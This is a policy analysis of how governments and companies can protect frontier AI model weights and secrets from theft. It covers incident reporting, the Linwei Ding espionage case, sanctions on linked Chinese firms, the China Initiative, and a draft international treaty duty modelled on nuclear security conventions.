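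Congress could use defence contracts to require companies to report incidents. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from June, usefully defines an incident to include credible evidence that someone stole or tried to steal weights, and attempts by foreign adversaries to get at secrets through compromised staff. Failed attempts are worth reporting because they show what attackers are after before a theft succeeds.

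### Sharing warnings

AI companies can warn each other about fake job applicants, stolen passwords and new methods of attack, as well as distillation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

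The forum's members are large American companies. Smaller developers, cloud providers and data suppliers like Mercor also hold secrets, and some are easier to break into. Urgent warnings should go to companies that need them, whether or not they are members.

Competition law is another obstacle, as the companies found when they tried to share information about distillation. An *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Latta proposed in 2026, would exempt companies that exchange information on AI security risks in good faith and only for security. It would also let them coordinate to reduce such risks by delaying work. Agreeing on when to release a product is very different from sharing the address of a hacker's server, so Congress could permit information sharing quickly and take more time to consider joint delays.

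Government intelligence is harder to share because it may reveal a source. The Senate intelligence bill refers to "cleared industry personnel", company employees who hold a security clearance and need the information. Suppose three of these employees at one company learn that a foreign service is using a particular contractor's accounts. The warning is useless if they can't tell the engineer who controls those accounts. Agencies should therefore write a second version of the warning that leaves out the source and states the action to take, such as "close these 12 accounts today".

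The clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 handles software flaws. This is useful to AI companies, which run a lot of other people's code, but it does not cover foreign recruiters' approaches to engineers. Companies need somewhere to report these approaches too, and the FBI is the natural choice in the United States. It can compare reports from several companies and notice when the same recruiter has contacted all of them.

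### Secrecy and oversight

Secrecy protects information from spies, but it can also hide poor security or a misuse of government power. US agencies and AI companies faced this difficulty in late 2026. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), published by Axios, reported that three companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly because China might steal it. The public learned of this months after the private conversations began.

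VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". By his account, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He calls the administration's approach to encryption smart and proactive. But an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing gives a company little assurance if officials can stop its model through a private request. Outsiders also cannot tell whether such requests are fair.

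The rules under discussion go further. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that the NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography research and getting a first look at significant findings. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the government's right to make such decisions about encryption. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that other independent experts and large companies think such controls would harm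 national security.

The NSA answered that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026), but it did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The pause may well have been wise, since real weaknesses in widely used encryption could do enormous damage if they leaked. The government could still have told the congressional intelligence committees in confidence how many requests it had made, under what authority and when each would end.

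Without checks on secrecy, officials can use it to hide embarrassing information. In 1947 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents about experiments on people if releasing them might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Many of the details stayed secret until the 1990s. Current US rules forbid officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but someone with access has to notice a violation and object.

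Most overseers do not need the secret itself. A regulator checking whether a company's weights are safe needs to know how many people can copy them and whether the last team of testers got a dummy file out. It does not need the training method or a network diagram. Different people can see different amounts:

- **The public** gets the company's security goals, the date of its last outside test and whether it fixed what the testers found.
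- **Regulators** read the full test report on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.
- **Outside testers** get the access that an attacker might have, under a contract that forbids them to keep copies but allows them to tell the regulator about serious problems.
- **Legislators with clearances** learn how often agencies have restricted a model or a line of research, and why.

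Companies will sometimes redact too much from what they publish. SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true. EU law more simply gives the AI Office access to trade secrets and requires it to keep them confidential.

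Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, and trade secret law already protects some of them. US law gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. But leaving model weights on a poorly protected server may not violate any US law, so an employee who reports it could fall outside the immunity even if the danger to the public is serious.

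SB 53 protects staff whose job is to deal with the most serious risks, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous way to report those risks internally. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further and protect employees who report security lapses, such as a badly protected server, that could let a foreign state or anyone else acquire advanced AI.

Employees who object to a secret government request may be unable to use the usual channels for classified complaints, which serve agency staff and contractors. A company that agrees to such a request should find out in writing which inspector general its staff can go to. It should then tell everyone who knows about the request, before the work stops.

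## Prosecuting and sanctioning theft after it happens

When someone steals an AI secret, US prosecutors can charge the thief and the owner can sue. Since January 2023, a law has also authorized the president to sanction foreigners who benefit from the theft. None of this makes the information secret again. The penalties work best against an employee who lives in the United States. They sometimes hurt foreign companies, but there is little evidence that they change what foreign intelligence services do.

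### Two crimes and a civil claim

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) federal crimes. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court.

| | Economic espionage | Theft of trade secrets | Civil claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Knowingly stole, copied, received or possessed a trade secret without permission | The same | Improperly acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret |
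| Link to trade | None needed | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | The same as for theft |
| Who was meant to benefit | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone but the owner, and the benefit must be economic | Does not matter |
| Harm to the owner | Does not matter | The thief intended it or knew it would happen | Affects the damages |
| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
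| Maximum for one person | 15 years and $5 million per count | 10 years and $250,000 per count | The owner's losses and the thief's gains, up to tripled for wilful and malicious theft |

An engineer who copies a chip design for a rival in Texas commits theft, but one who copies it for a Chinese army laboratory commits economic espionage, even if the army only wants to study the design and nobody profits. Copying it for a private Chinese company is economic espionage only if the company's ties to the state make it a foreign instrumentality, or if the engineer intends or knows that the state will benefit.

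Prosecutors also have to prove that the thief had this intention or knowledge at the time of the crime. In the most important AI case so far, they failed to prove it.

### How the files left Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He continued this for about a year.

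The files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that more than 2,000 pages of confidential material were taken. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* says the government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The larger figure probably includes files that prosecutors did not treat as trade secrets, since the trial concerned only 105 documents.

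By June 2022 Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese AI start-up. In 2023 he founded his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the original indictment, Google first noticed Ding uploading files in early December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but he did not mention his earlier uploads. Later that month, after he had resigned, Google learned he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance while he was abroad.

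Google discovered the full theft about 19 months after the first upload, too late to stop the copying. It did so by following up one suspicious upload and a tip about a conference.

### The verdict and the acquittal

*Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported that the FBI arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft. In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret.

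At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already in patents. The lawyers also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell any of it. Prosecutors answered that the files would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that took Google over ten years to build.

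On 29 January the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but the conviction lasted less than seven months.

Judge Vince Chhabria was troubled by the gap between the theft and the evidence of Ding's intent. The government had told the jury that Ding committed the theft between May 2022 and April 2023. Its evidence that he wanted to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese state came from September and October 2023, and he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai late that year. In his application he wrote that he planned to help China reach the "international level" in computing infrastructure. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did months later.

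Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with the state from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria doubted that they had put the second argument to the jury. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his view that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which made a plan to help a government harder to believe.

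The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says prosecutors never proved that Ding was working for China. Proving that he knew the theft would benefit the state would have been enough. The government might have done better to charge him separately with possessing the stolen files in late 2023, because possession is also a crime under section 1831 and by then he was seeking the state's support.

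On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. It gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. He had faced up to 175 years on the 14 original counts and up to 70 on the seven that remained.

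MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions and Ding is appealing the theft convictions. The government's appeal has some chance of succeeding because the appeals court will consider the question afresh and must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. If it disagrees with Chhabria, it can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

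A simpler charge can bring a longer sentence. Chenguang Gong, a chip designer in California and a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that made sensors for detecting missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. His case shows that prosecutors can get a serious penalty without proving anything about a foreign state, though it does not show what Ding deserved, because Gong's files had direct military uses. Prosecutors similarly brought a charge of illegal interception against the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room.

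### When the beneficiary is abroad

Ding and Gong were both in California, where the FBI could arrest them, but the company that ends up with a stolen secret is often abroad.

ASML won a case in California state court against Xtal, a former ASML engineer's start-up, over software that helps chipmakers print very fine patterns accurately. Xtal had already gone bankrupt and could not pay the award of more than $800 million. Jensen told Congress that by then people linked to Xtal had stolen over 2 million lines of code.

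DJEL, a company linked to Xtal, was doing business in China, but ASML could not collect the award from it because the award was against Xtal. ASML also had difficulty investigating DJEL in China, and eventually asked its own customers not to deal with DJEL.

Jensen thinks China's official endorsement of DJEL, after the company's affiliate had lost in court, severely weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits. He is right that the judgment did not deter Chinese officials from endorsing the company, but this does not show that they ordered the theft. ASML said in 2019 that a handful of its own employees had stolen from it, and it rejected talk of a national conspiracy.

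Civil claims are more useful against a foreign company that sells to Americans. The radio maker Motorola won a large award in Chicago in 2020 against Hytera, a Chinese competitor with American customers. In 2024 an appeals court confirmed that the Defend Trade Secrets Act can cover sales abroad if part of the wrongdoing happened in the United States. A judgment can therefore hurt a Chinese AI company that wants American customers, but a company that serves only China can ignore it.

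Prosecutors have the same difficulty with companies. In 2014 a judge sentenced Walter Liew, a California businessman, to 15 years for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group. Prosecutors never convicted Pangang, and the Justice Department dropped that case for good in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*. The law firm calls criminal court "often the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result".

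### Sanctions on companies linked to Ding

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law on 5 January 2023 and is meant for people whom US courts cannot reach. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) sets out how it works. The president has to determine that there has been a significant theft of trade secrets from Americans, and that it seriously threatens, or is reasonably likely to threaten, US national security, foreign policy or the economy. Sanctions must then follow against any foreign person or company that:

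- knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it,
- gave it significant financial, material or technological support,
- is owned or controlled by such a person or company, or acted on its behalf, or
- is the chief executive or a board member of such a company.

Companies face at least five of 12 possible measures. Individuals have their property frozen and cannot get a visa.

The government first used the law in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, had sold the broker eight components of such tools for cryptocurrency. Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison. The government sanctioned the broker, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates because they were beyond the reach of US prosecutors.

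On 19 October it did the same to five Chinese entities connected to Ding. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the State Department's reasons:

| Entity | Reason |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | Knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it |
| MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm | Gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake |
| Two MiraclePlus funds and a company that one of them owns | Links of ownership or control to MiraclePlus |

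OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists the measures. They freeze any property the targets have under US control and ban nearly all transactions with them, though Americans may still import goods from them. US banks may not lend any of them more than $10 million in a year. The targets can't use the US financial system for payments or foreign exchange, and Americans may not buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. Businesses have until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, but the extra time does not apply to Zhisuan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

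The sanctions came two months after Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help China's government. They are consistent with his finding because the sanctions law requires no link to a government, and a benefit to a private start-up is enough. Officials can also impose sanctions without a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt. A company that objects has to ask the Treasury to remove it from the list or sue before judges who usually defer to the executive on national security.

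This makes sanctions faster than prosecution, and easier to get wrong. EconoTimes points out that the State Department's finding does not establish that MiraclePlus took Google's files. The firm was sanctioned for investing in Zhisuan, and King & Spalding's summary of the law mentions knowledge only for those who take part in a theft or benefit from it, not for those who support it. An investor that believed a founder's claims about his expertise could therefore lose access to the dollar. It is also hard to see how a theft that a judge called feeble was a significant threat to the country, unless the State Department has evidence that did not come out at trial. The department should publish as much of any such evidence as it safely can.

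There is a practical case for sanctioning the investor, MiraclePlus. Zhisuan probably had few assets in the United States to freeze, and Ding had already lost his job and his freedom. MiraclePlus has more to lose because it backs many start-ups, some of which will want American customers or investors. Other Chinese funds now have a reason to ask a former Google engineer where his technology came from, which no prison sentence for Ding would have given them.

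China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry also said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. It soon spread to university researchers who had not told their employers or US funding agencies about links to Chinese institutions. Prosecutors charged most of them with fraud or false statements rather than theft.

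Several of the university cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021 after a jury could not reach a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose the links he was accused of hiding. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three of them and an appeals court overturned the last one in 2024.

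By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. That figure makes the cases look weaker than they were, because many of the remaining defendants were in China or still awaiting trial.

The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no sign of bias in prosecutors' decisions and that real concerns about national security had driven them. But he thought that grouping cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

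Supporters can point to convictions in actual theft cases. A judge sentenced Xiaorong You to 14 years for stealing Coca-Cola's coating formulas, and a jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng of conspiring to commit economic espionage against General Electric. Supporters also argue that undisclosed foreign contracts can create real conflicts of interest, and that universities took disclosure seriously only once people faced prison. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive the programme, but the bill never became law.

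The programme frightened many people who had done nothing wrong. Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities from late 2021 to early 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The survey probably overrepresents the most worried, since they had more reason to answer, and hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic must have added to their fear. Even so, if a small fraction of those scientists left, they took far more knowledge than the failed prosecutions could have protected.

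AI companies employ many Chinese-born researchers, so a similar programme aimed at them could do similar damage. The success of the theft cases suggests that prosecutors would do better to investigate evidence that someone took a secret, and leave forgotten paperwork to universities and funding agencies. The Justice Department moved some way towards this in 2023, when it set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with the Commerce Department. The strike force targets several hostile states, and its title doesn't name any of them.

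Ding's lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, but Judge Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

### Whether penalties deter

A penalty can deter only people it can reach.

| Who | Prosecution | Lawsuit | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee living in the United States | Prison is a real risk | Possible, but few employees could pay the damages | Rarely relevant |
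| A foreign company with American customers | Possible, though slow | Effective | Effective |
| A foreign company without them | Little effect | Little effect | Block dollar payments and American investment |
| An intelligence officer at home | Only if the officer travels | None | Little effect |

The chance of getting caught deters employees more than the length of the sentence does, as criminologists have generally found for other crimes. Suppose a thief has a 20 per cent chance of conviction and would serve one year if convicted. The expected sentence is 2.4 months, and tripling either the chance or the sentence raises it to 7.2 months. But an engineer who thinks nobody will notice the theft gives little thought to the sentence, so companies deter more theft by catching most thieves than judges do by sentencing a few harshly.

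Nobody knows what share of AI thefts lead to a conviction, because the total number of thefts is unknown. The known cases suggest that prosecutors usually win once they have a defendant in court and evidence of copying, but do much worse when they have to prove a link to a state. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine that proof. Companies can help by recording what an employee copied and when, so that prosecutors can compare those records with the employee's dealings abroad.

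US prosecutors have convicted at least one foreign intelligence officer of economic espionage. Xu Yanjun, of China's Ministry of State Security, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet an engineer from GE Aviation, which was already working with the FBI. Belgian police arrested him, and a US judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. His arrest may have made other officers more careful about travelling, but an intelligence service has less reason to stop sending officers abroad if it expects to get them back.

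The best evidence that penalties can influence a state comes from 2014 and 2015. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies and threatened sanctions the following year. In September 2015 Xi Jinping agreed that China would not support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had been falling since mid-2014.

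The charges came at about the time the decline began, so they may have contributed. But China was also reorganising its army and cracking down on officers who hacked for private profit, and some of the hacking moved to better-trained groups that were harder to detect. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Sanctions worth billions might have more effect than charges against officers who never leave China, but the five entities punished in October 2026 are much too small to test that.

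## Designing an international duty to protect AI secrets

Prosecution and sanctions rarely reach a foreign intelligence service, so governments may also want agreements with each other. These could contain either of two promises that people often confuse. One is a promise not to steal, under which a state keeps its own spies and contractors away from other countries' secrets. The other is a duty to protect, under which a state makes sure that dangerous secrets on its own territory are hard for anyone to steal.

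A state can accept a duty to protect AI secrets and still spy on others. This makes the duty more realistic, because governments already want to guard their own technology and few will give up espionage. No treaty imposes such a duty for AI. A worldwide treaty is unlikely soon, but allies could agree on one, and the United States and China could cooperate against theft by criminals.

### Why one country's security matters to others

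If a criminal gang steals a model from a company in California and uses it to attack a hospital in Spain, Spain suffers from security decisions it had no part in. Each government counts only the losses of its own citizens, so it underinvests in security for the same reason companies do.

The least secure holder contributes most of the risk. Suppose two countries hold equally capable models, and the yearly chance of theft is 2 per cent in the more secure country and 20 per cent in the other. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is 21.6 per cent. Halving the more secure country's risk lowers that to 20.8 per cent, while halving the less secure country's risk lowers it to 11.8 per cent. The more secure country may therefore protect itself better by paying for security improvements abroad than by improving its own security.

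This argument has limits. If one country has a far better model than the others, its security matters much more than theirs. A theft also does not harm every other country, because the state whose spies get the model expects to benefit.

### What existing law covers

| Rule | Binding? | Forbids states to steal AI secrets? | Requires states to guard them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS agreement, Article 39 | Yes | Disputed | No |
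| US-China commitment, 2015 | No | Only online theft meant to help companies | No |
| G20 commitment, 2015 | No | Only online theft meant to help companies | No |
| UN norms on state conduct online, 2015 | No | Not specifically | Only if the state treats them as critical infrastructure |

Article 39 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement requires members to let people and companies stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote extends this to third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that someone had broken a confidence to get the information. A start-up that accepts a rival's files from a former employee could therefore be liable.

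The article does little to prevent theft by a state. Lawyers disagree about whether it restricts a government's own spying abroad or only requires the government to have certain laws at home. It also puts no duty on owners to guard their secrets, so an AI company that fails to take reasonable steps to keep its model secret loses the article's protection but breaks no rule, even if the model's theft endangers other countries.

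In September 2015, Xi Jinping agreed with the United States that neither country would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 leaders adopted similar wording that November. Chinese intrusions fell temporarily, but in December 2018 Britain joined the United States in accusing China of breaking its word. Britain said a Chinese hacking group's campaign was inconsistent with both the G20 commitment and a separate Chinese promise to Britain.

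A state could keep these promises and still steal a frontier model. They cover only online theft for commercial purposes, so they do not prohibit bribing an engineer or hacking a company to get its model for military use. The distinction between military and commercial spying made some sense for turbine software, but it makes much less sense for a model that can both write malware and serve customers.

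The 11 UN norms, all voluntary, come from a group of government experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians. Under them, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online, and should protect their critical infrastructure. None of the norms mentions trade secrets.

It is also unclear whether spying breaks international law. No general treaty bans it in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial study by international lawyers, concluded that online espionage is not unlawful in itself but that how it is done may be. France considers a state's cyberattack on French systems a breach of its sovereignty, while Britain has said that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids such intrusions. A government that wants a clear ban on stealing AI secrets would have to negotiate one.

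### Two precedents from nuclear security

International law already requires states to guard some dangerous things. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* orders every state to "account for and secure" nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials. States must also pass laws against private trafficking in them and report their progress to a committee. The resolution invites countries with the means to help those without.

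This route is fast. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A* records that the Council adopted the resolution by consensus after seven months of negotiation. It also describes a dispute over whether the Council, which had mostly responded to particular threats, may impose general obligations on all members. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effect would depend largely on the committee and on states willing to support it. Any of the five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto a similar resolution on AI.

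Resolution 1540 targets terrorists and smugglers. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which leaves out an intelligence officer who steals on orders.

The *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) is a closer model. Each party must protect its civilian nuclear material against theft, under a law that provides for licences, inspections and penalties. The operator is mainly responsible for security, and the regulator should be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. The level of protection depends on the threat, how attractive the material is to a thief and how much harm its theft could do.

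The convention also shows how slow treaties can be. States adopted the amendment containing this duty in 2005, but it entered into force only in 2016, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, which lists 138 parties. If an AI treaty took 11 years, the models it was meant to protect would be obsolete long before it took effect.

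### A draft duty, clause by clause

A nuclear site can detect missing plutonium by measuring what remains, but an AI developer can't detect a copied model this way because the original stays in place. This difference affects almost every clause that drafters might borrow from nuclear agreements for an AI agreement.

**Scope.** *The duty covers the weights of any model that could greatly help its user attack computers, build weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research, unless an equally capable model is free to download.*

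The duty to protect a model has to expire automatically because the model's advantage lasts months, unlike the danger from plutonium, which lasts thousands of years. If the lag in hacking ability stays at the recent four to seven months, most models would leave the duty's scope within a year of release. A threshold based on training computation would be easier to apply than a test of ability, but it would cover outdated models and miss efficient new ones.

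Algorithmic secrets are harder to include. A treaty that required states to guard what researchers remember would give governments a reason to restrict where those researchers travel and whom they talk to. It is better to let companies and national law protect these secrets, even though some are worth as much to a thief as a model.

The nuclear convention excludes military material, and states would want the same exclusion for AI. But the same model can serve both a defense ministry and the public, so a government could avoid the duty by calling its best models military. The duty could instead cover every copy of a model and exempt military sites only from outside checks.

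**Minimum security.** *Each state requires holders of covered weights to withstand a named class of attacker, and appoints a regulator to test whether they do.*

The convention requires states to apply its principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". An AI agreement could set more exact requirements by using RAND's security levels, for example SL3 for most covered models and SL4 for those that can automate AI research. It would need a transition period because companies would take time to reach SL4.

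A rule on nuclear transport is also worth copying. Parties may not export nuclear material without assurances that it will be protected on the way. A state could forbid companies to send covered weights to an overseas data centre unless the host country has accepted the duty. Otherwise a company could meet the standard at home and keep a badly guarded copy abroad.

**Criminal law.** *Each state makes it a crime to steal covered weights, to organise such a theft, or to possess or pass on weights knowing that they are stolen.*

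The convention has a similar list of crimes, and parties must extradite suspects or consider prosecuting them. This would help against gangs and dishonest employees but do little against spies, whose own government is unlikely to prosecute them for following orders.

If a stolen model leaks onto the internet, millions of people may download it, which cannot happen with plutonium. The clause should therefore exempt ordinary users and target people who steal weights, sell them or use them to cause harm.

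**Notice of theft.** *A state that has credible evidence of a theft tells the other parties within three days and describes what the model can do.*

Under the convention, states inform others they think are concerned "as soon as possible". This is one of the most useful clauses, even though a company may take months to notice that its model was stolen, and its government may then stay silent to avoid embarrassment. If a thief has a private advantage in hacking for seven months, the low end of the earlier estimate, and the owner discovers the theft after one month, a warning can still help other countries for the remaining six.

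Countries that receive a warning but don't have the model cannot find out which of their systems it could break into. The owner's government should therefore also arrange for defenders abroad to have their most important software checked with the original model, and the defenders would need only the results.

**Help with recovery.** *A state that receives a request for help preserves evidence, shuts down servers that hold stolen weights and has the copies deleted.*

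Parties to the nuclear convention must return stolen material that they recover, but the owner of a stolen model does not need it back. Partial recovery is also worth much less for models than for nuclear material. If police recover nine of ten stolen kilograms of plutonium, the thief has too little left for a bomb, but a thief who keeps one of ten copies of a model still has the complete model. If there are five copies and the police have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, they have a 59 per cent chance of finding them all.

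Denying thieves the chips they need to run a stolen model may work better than searching for the stolen files. States can ask cloud companies to look for customers running stolen models, though this would not stop a government with its own data centres.

**No use of stolen models.** *No state agency runs, copies or trains on weights that it knows are stolen, whoever stole them.*

This clause would reduce the reward for theft, including theft that a state merely tolerates, but it would also be the easiest to break in secret. An agency could use the stolen model to train a smaller one, delete the original and deny everything. A signature hidden in the weights survives some further training, but nobody has shown that it would carry over to a new model trained only on the stolen one's answers.

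The clause still has some value because a large military programme needs many people, any of whom might talk. But an agreement should not depend on it, and if negotiators have to drop a clause to get signatures, they should drop this one.

### China's efforts to guard its own AI

China has spent much of 2026 trying to stop its AI from leaving the country. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. By September, some spouses and children needed it even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. It was unclear whether this applied to every family.

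China has also adopted rules that extend confidentiality to data and algorithms, and has run a month-long campaign against theft that covered employees who change jobs, according to The Sun Daily's *China tightens trade secret rules amid tech rivalry* (2026). Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* reports that the rules ban theft by electronic intrusion and apply to some thefts outside China.

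In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. One source said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence that such a law is planned. The Straits Times, which carried the story as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), adds that it was unclear when or if any restrictions would take effect.

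The draft export controls of 16 October are much firmer evidence. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public would be exempt. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would do the same for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

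Since 15 September, China has also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger its "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that officials could define such terms vaguely and adjust them easily. This is a reason to word an international duty narrowly. If the duty were simply to prevent leaks, a government could cite it to justify barring scientists from leaving the country.

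These measures show that the Chinese government thinks it has secrets worth guarding. They are weaker evidence that it would accept an international duty, because all of them let China decide what to protect and how well.

### Whether rivals would sign

A government that agrees to better security everywhere also makes its own spies' work harder. Suppose Chinese officials think that each year their spies have a 10 per cent chance of stealing a leading American model, and that criminals or other states have a 5 per cent chance. An agreement that halved both would cost China five percentage points of opportunity and spare it 2.5 points of danger. It should sign only if it expects a theft by somebody else to harm it at least twice as much as a theft of its own would help. (The figures are invented, and leave out the benefits and costs of better security in China.)

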